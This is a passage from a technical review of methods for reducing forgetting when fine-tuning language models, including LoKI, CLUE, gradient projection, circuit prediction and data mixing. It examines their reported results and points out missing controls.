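Path patching and gradient rankings select components that matter to the target task. In *LoKI*, Wang, Ping and colleagues instead select weights that matter least to what the model already knows. They train only the last matrix of each MLP layer, which writes the layer's output to the residual stream. Each row of this matrix produces one coordinate of the output.

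To score a row, they run the model on MMLU questions and scale that row's output, z, up to its normal value in seven steps. The score is the average gradient of the answer's logit L over those steps:

score = (1/7) × Σ ∂L(kz/7) / ∂z, for k = 1 to 7

For each question, they mark a fixed percentage of rows in every layer, choosing those with the lowest scores. They then train the rows marked most often across all questions, taking the same number from each layer.

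Choosing which rows of a matrix to update can confine the change to output coordinates that matter little to other tasks, or at least to MMLU. But an update for one task reaches another through the overlap between their inputs, and choosing rows can't reduce that overlap because every row receives the same input.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to call software functions. They measured forgetting as the average percentage drop from the model's original score across six tests, including factual recall, mathematics and programming. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that splits the original weights into a size and a direction, trains the size directly and uses LoRA to change the direction.

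| Training | Parameters trained | Function-calling accuracy | Average loss on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 42 million | 58.3 | 16.1% |
| DoRA | 43 million | 58.9 | 4.9% |
| LoKI, 10% of rows | 188 million | 56.8 | 0.3% |
| LoKI, 30% of rows | 563 million | 58.9 | 1.2% |
| LoKI, 30% of rows, with LoRA | 16 million | 57.2 | 1.3% |

LoKI with 30% of rows matched DoRA on the target task and lost a quarter as much performance on other tasks, although it trained 13 times as many parameters. This is good evidence that training fewer parameters is not what protects other abilities. The LoRA baseline is weaker evidence, because the dataset's creators had already trained that model and it was not tuned to limit forgetting. It scored 42.8% on WinoGrande, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so it probably failed to answer in the expected form at least some of the time.

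In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to rate how relevant a text is to a search query. When they raised the share of trained rows from 10% to 30% and lowered the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁶, the average loss in scores fell from 8.9% to 0.5%. They attribute the better retention to the lower learning rate. The 30% version still lost 4.3 points on TriviaQA, or 18% of its original score, but a 7.4-point gain on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, offset that loss in the average.

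To test the selection rule, they trained 10% of the rows in the same model in three ways.

| Rows trained | Average loss on general tests |
|---|---|
| Least important, same number from each layer | 8.9% |
| Least important anywhere in the model | 30.5% |
| Most important anywhere in the model | 39.0% |

Choosing the least important rows instead of the most important reduced the loss by nine points, and spreading them evenly across layers reduced it by another 22 points. The even spread may account for most of LoKI's advantage. A random selection would also be spread almost evenly, so the lack of a random control is a serious gap.

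Training the least important rows also reduced performance on the target task. The extended version of *LoKI* (2025) reports that training the most important rows matched full fine-tuning on how often the top search result was relevant, while training the least important rows anywhere in the model scored 2.6% lower. Even the least important rows affected general performance. When Wang and colleagues set the bottom 1% of rows in the Llama model to zero, its general scores fell by 11%, compared with 37% for the top 1%.

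### Finding conflicts between circuits

Knowing that a component matters to other tasks doesn't tell us whether fine-tuning for the target task has to change it. To address this, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, compare a circuit for hazardous knowledge that the model should unlearn with a circuit for a task that it should retain. The paper calls the circuits' components neurons, but they include MLP layers and the query, key and value matrices of individual attention heads.

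Like the circuit-conflict measure described earlier, CLUE translates each circuit into logical rules. Each component has the value 1 (keep) or 0 (change). Suppose component A or B alone is enough to produce a hazardous answer, while the retained task needs both A and C. Unlearning then requires changing A and B, and retention requires keeping A and C. Training can change B freely, C should stay frozen, and A is in conflict. If the hazardous answer needed both A and B, changing B alone would be enough, and A would not be in conflict even though both circuits contain it.

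A solver applies this reasoning to the full circuits and looks for the assignment with the fewest conflicts. CLUE then trains the components it can change freely for one pass on only the unlearning data. After that, it trains the conflicting components for five passes on data from both tasks.

Chen and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, using questions about cyberattacks as the material to unlearn and sentiment classification as the task to retain. The solver marked 44% of the model's components as in conflict and only 4% as free for training to change. Nearly all MLP layers contained conflicts. Avoiding shared components would therefore have left very little to train.

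CLUE reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions from 55.5% to 26.7%, about what guessing among four options would give. Accuracy on sentiment rose from 72.7% to 91.0%, as expected, since the second stage trained on sentiment data. But CLUE did not protect the model's wider abilities. The average on seven other tests of general ability fell from 62.4% to 38.8%, almost the same as the 38.4% for WAGLE, an earlier method that does not separate the two circuits.

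When Chen and colleagues let every weight change in the second stage, sentiment accuracy was 26 points lower and the general average five points lower than with CLUE's restriction, while unlearning was almost the same. The restriction therefore helped, but CLUE trains about 58% of the weights. The main experiments include no random selection of that size, so it is unclear whether finding the conflicts explains the benefit.

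### Constraining the direction of the update

Another approach allows training to change a shared matrix but removes the part of the update that would affect other tasks. Researchers first record the inputs that the matrix receives on those tasks. They then use singular value decomposition to find the k directions that best account for these inputs, and make them the columns of a matrix U. The columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so the projection matrix

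P = I − UUᵀ

removes whatever part of a vector lies along them. If G is the gradient of the target error for the weights W, the update becomes

W_new = W − ηGP

For one example from task A, G is δ_A x_Aᵀ, so the output for an input x_B from task B changes by −η δ_A (x_Aᵀ P x_B). If x_B lies entirely within the protected directions, P x_B is zero and the output does not change.

In the earlier example, x_A was (1, 0) and x_B was (0.3, 0.95). Protecting the direction of x_B by projection turns x_A into about (0.91, −0.29), at right angles to x_B. The output for A still moves 91% as far as before. But if the cosine between the inputs were 0.9 instead of 0.3, A's output would move only 19% as far at the same learning rate. Projection therefore slows learning on A more when the tasks share more. It also blocks helpful changes to B along with harmful ones.

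The guarantee has two other weaknesses. Training earlier layers changes the inputs that later matrices receive on task B, which can move those inputs outside the protected directions. Adam also rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so the projection has to come after the rescaling, or the final update may still change B.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) proposes a version called low-rank circuit projection, which applies the projection only to layers whose internal activity changed most in an earlier fine-tuning run. No causal test selects these layers, so they are not a circuit in the usual sense. The paper reports these results for Llama 4 Scout, a model with 109 billion weights, after training on code and then on mathematics.

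| Training on mathematics | Code (earlier task) | Mathematics (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 35.1 | 76.8 |
| LoRA | 58.4 | 70.1 |
| Mixing in earlier data (10%) | 72.1 | 74.3 |
| Low-rank circuit projection | 74.8 | 75.1 |

The projection protected a number of directions equal to one fifth of the space's dimensions. Doubling that number raised the code score to 78.1% and lowered the mathematics score to 61.4%, the kind of trade-off expected from the algebra.

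There are strong reasons not to rely on these figures. The paper gives the same code score, 35.1%, for this model after training on mathematics alone and after mathematics followed by medicine. It also reports sequential fine-tuning of ten closed models, including GPT-5.5 High, but describes only querying frozen versions of them and doesn't explain how they were trained. Some references are garbled, with one conference listed as the "Micro-Conference on Machine Learning". The experiments used a form of Adam, but the paper doesn't say whether the projection came after Adam's rescaling.

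The comparison covers only one model and has no error bars. It also lacks the natural control, which is to protect an equal number of random directions. For now, the case for projection rests on its algebra rather than on this experiment.

### Predicting which components training will use

A circuit located before training can miss components that the model starts using later, as the experiments on moving circuits suggest. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen and colleagues try to predict the later circuit from a short trial run. They train the model for one pass on 1% of the data, at 1% of the usual learning rate. The resulting small weight change, Δθ, indicates the likely direction of full training.

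Let E be a component's causal effect on the target task in the original model, estimated by attribution patching, and let S(θ) be the gradient of that estimate with respect to the weights θ. The predicted effect after full training is

E_predicted = E + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

where K is how many times further full training is expected to go than the trial run. The formula averages the slope at the start and at the projected end, then multiplies it by the distance. Suppose that a component starts with an effect of 0.1, and that its slope per trial-sized step is 0.01 at first and 0.03 after 40 steps. Its predicted effect is 0.1 + 0.02 × 40, or 0.9, so a component that looked unimportant could end up near the top of the ranking. Chen and colleagues average the predictions over ten values of K, using larger values for tasks that the model can't yet do.

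The predictions were more accurate than using the original model's circuit, but still far from exact. On four simple language tasks, 28% to 36% of the top 50 predicted components were also in the top 50 after full fine-tuning, compared with 18% to 24% for the original model's circuit.

Chen and colleagues use the ranking in two ways. One version trains the top 20% of individual weights, which they call neurons. The other trains LoRA on every component but gives the more important ones higher ranks, averaging 8 overall. They compare both with earlier methods on Mistral-7B. In the table, "general" is the average score on other benchmarks.

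| Method | Logic: target | Logic: general | Language: target | Language: general | Arithmetic: target | Arithmetic: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 90.5 | 45.4 | 85.2 | 45.6 | 52.8 | 53.2 |
| CircuitLoRA | 97.7 | 60.6 | 85.1 | 61.6 | 98.6 | 59.7 |
| Predicted weights | 98.5 | 60.5 | 86.3 | 62.0 | 98.8 | 60.1 |
| Predicted LoRA ranks | 100.0 | 62.6 | 87.6 | 64.0 | 100.0 | 61.5 |

CircuitLoRA, the circuit-guided version of LoRA from Wang and colleagues, needs the circuit of a model that has already been fine-tuned, so it makes no predictions. Yet its general scores were only two or three points below those obtained with predicted LoRA ranks. Chen and colleagues suggest that LoRA may explain much of the advantage of their LoRA version over their weight-level version, because LoRA adapts well to simple tasks with a fixed format.

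LoRA can't fully explain the retention, because training the predicted weights without it retained about as much as CircuitLoRA did. But the table doesn't include ordinary LoRA or the original model's general score, so it can't show how much predicting the weights helps retention or how much any of these models forgot.

Chen and colleagues did run a random control, but report only its accuracy on the target tasks.

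| Selection | Logic, weights | Arithmetic, weights | Logic, LoRA ranks | Arithmetic, LoRA ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.3 | 43.8 | 99.6 | 76.4 |
| Circuit of the original model | 87.5 | 55.8 | 99.8 | 83.5 |
| Predicted | 98.5 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Prediction clearly helped the model learn arithmetic. On logic, the original model's circuit did slightly worse than random weights, which supports the concern that an early circuit can be a poor guide. But some baselines look badly tuned. Full fine-tuning scored only 15.7% on arithmetic questions with seven options, barely above guessing. The language scores in this experiment are also about ten points higher than in the main comparison, for no stated reason.

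The evidence for CircuitLoRA has a similar gap, because Wang and colleagues' main results include no retention scores. They compared CircuitLoRA with a version that gave the higher ranks to five random layers of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. CircuitLoRA reached 82.7% on addition and subtraction, and the random version reached 77.5%.

Even a perfect prediction of the future circuit would not reveal what else its components do. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that current methods can identify polysemantic neurons but cannot prevent training from damaging their other functions. They also trained models on several tasks at once and counted the components in conflict. Their method produced fewer conflicts than the other restricted methods, but full fine-tuning produced the fewest. Restricting training may therefore force tasks to share components when they would otherwise use separate ones.

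### Mixing in data from other tasks

Developers can also protect a task by including some of its data in the training. As in *Navigating by Old Maps*, the loss becomes the target error plus λ times the error on the retained task B. One small step of gradient descent then changes the error on B by

−η (g_A · g_B + λ‖g_B‖²)

The first term is the target task's effect on B, which is harmful when the two tasks' gradients conflict. The second term always reduces B's error. It is close to zero while the model performs B well and grows if training starts to damage B. This correction applies to every trained weight, whether or not A and B share it, so developers don't need to find a circuit.

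The main limitation of mixing in data from retained tasks is how few abilities that data may cover. CLUE's second stage does this with one retained task, and it protected sentiment classification but not general ability. When Chen and colleagues varied the number of retained tasks from one to ten, general scores rose as tasks were added, and seven tasks matched the result of using MMLU, a much broader set. However, unlearning became less complete because more of the components were in conflict.

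Most of the selection methods also need such data. CLUE uses it to find conflicts, and projection uses it to choose which directions to protect. LoKI can score its rows with 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, or 2,850 in all. The obvious baseline is to mix those questions into the training data for full fine-tuning or LoRA and compare retention at the same target score. Wang and colleagues don't report this comparison for LoKI, so it is unknown whether choosing rows protects a model better than rehearsing the same questions.
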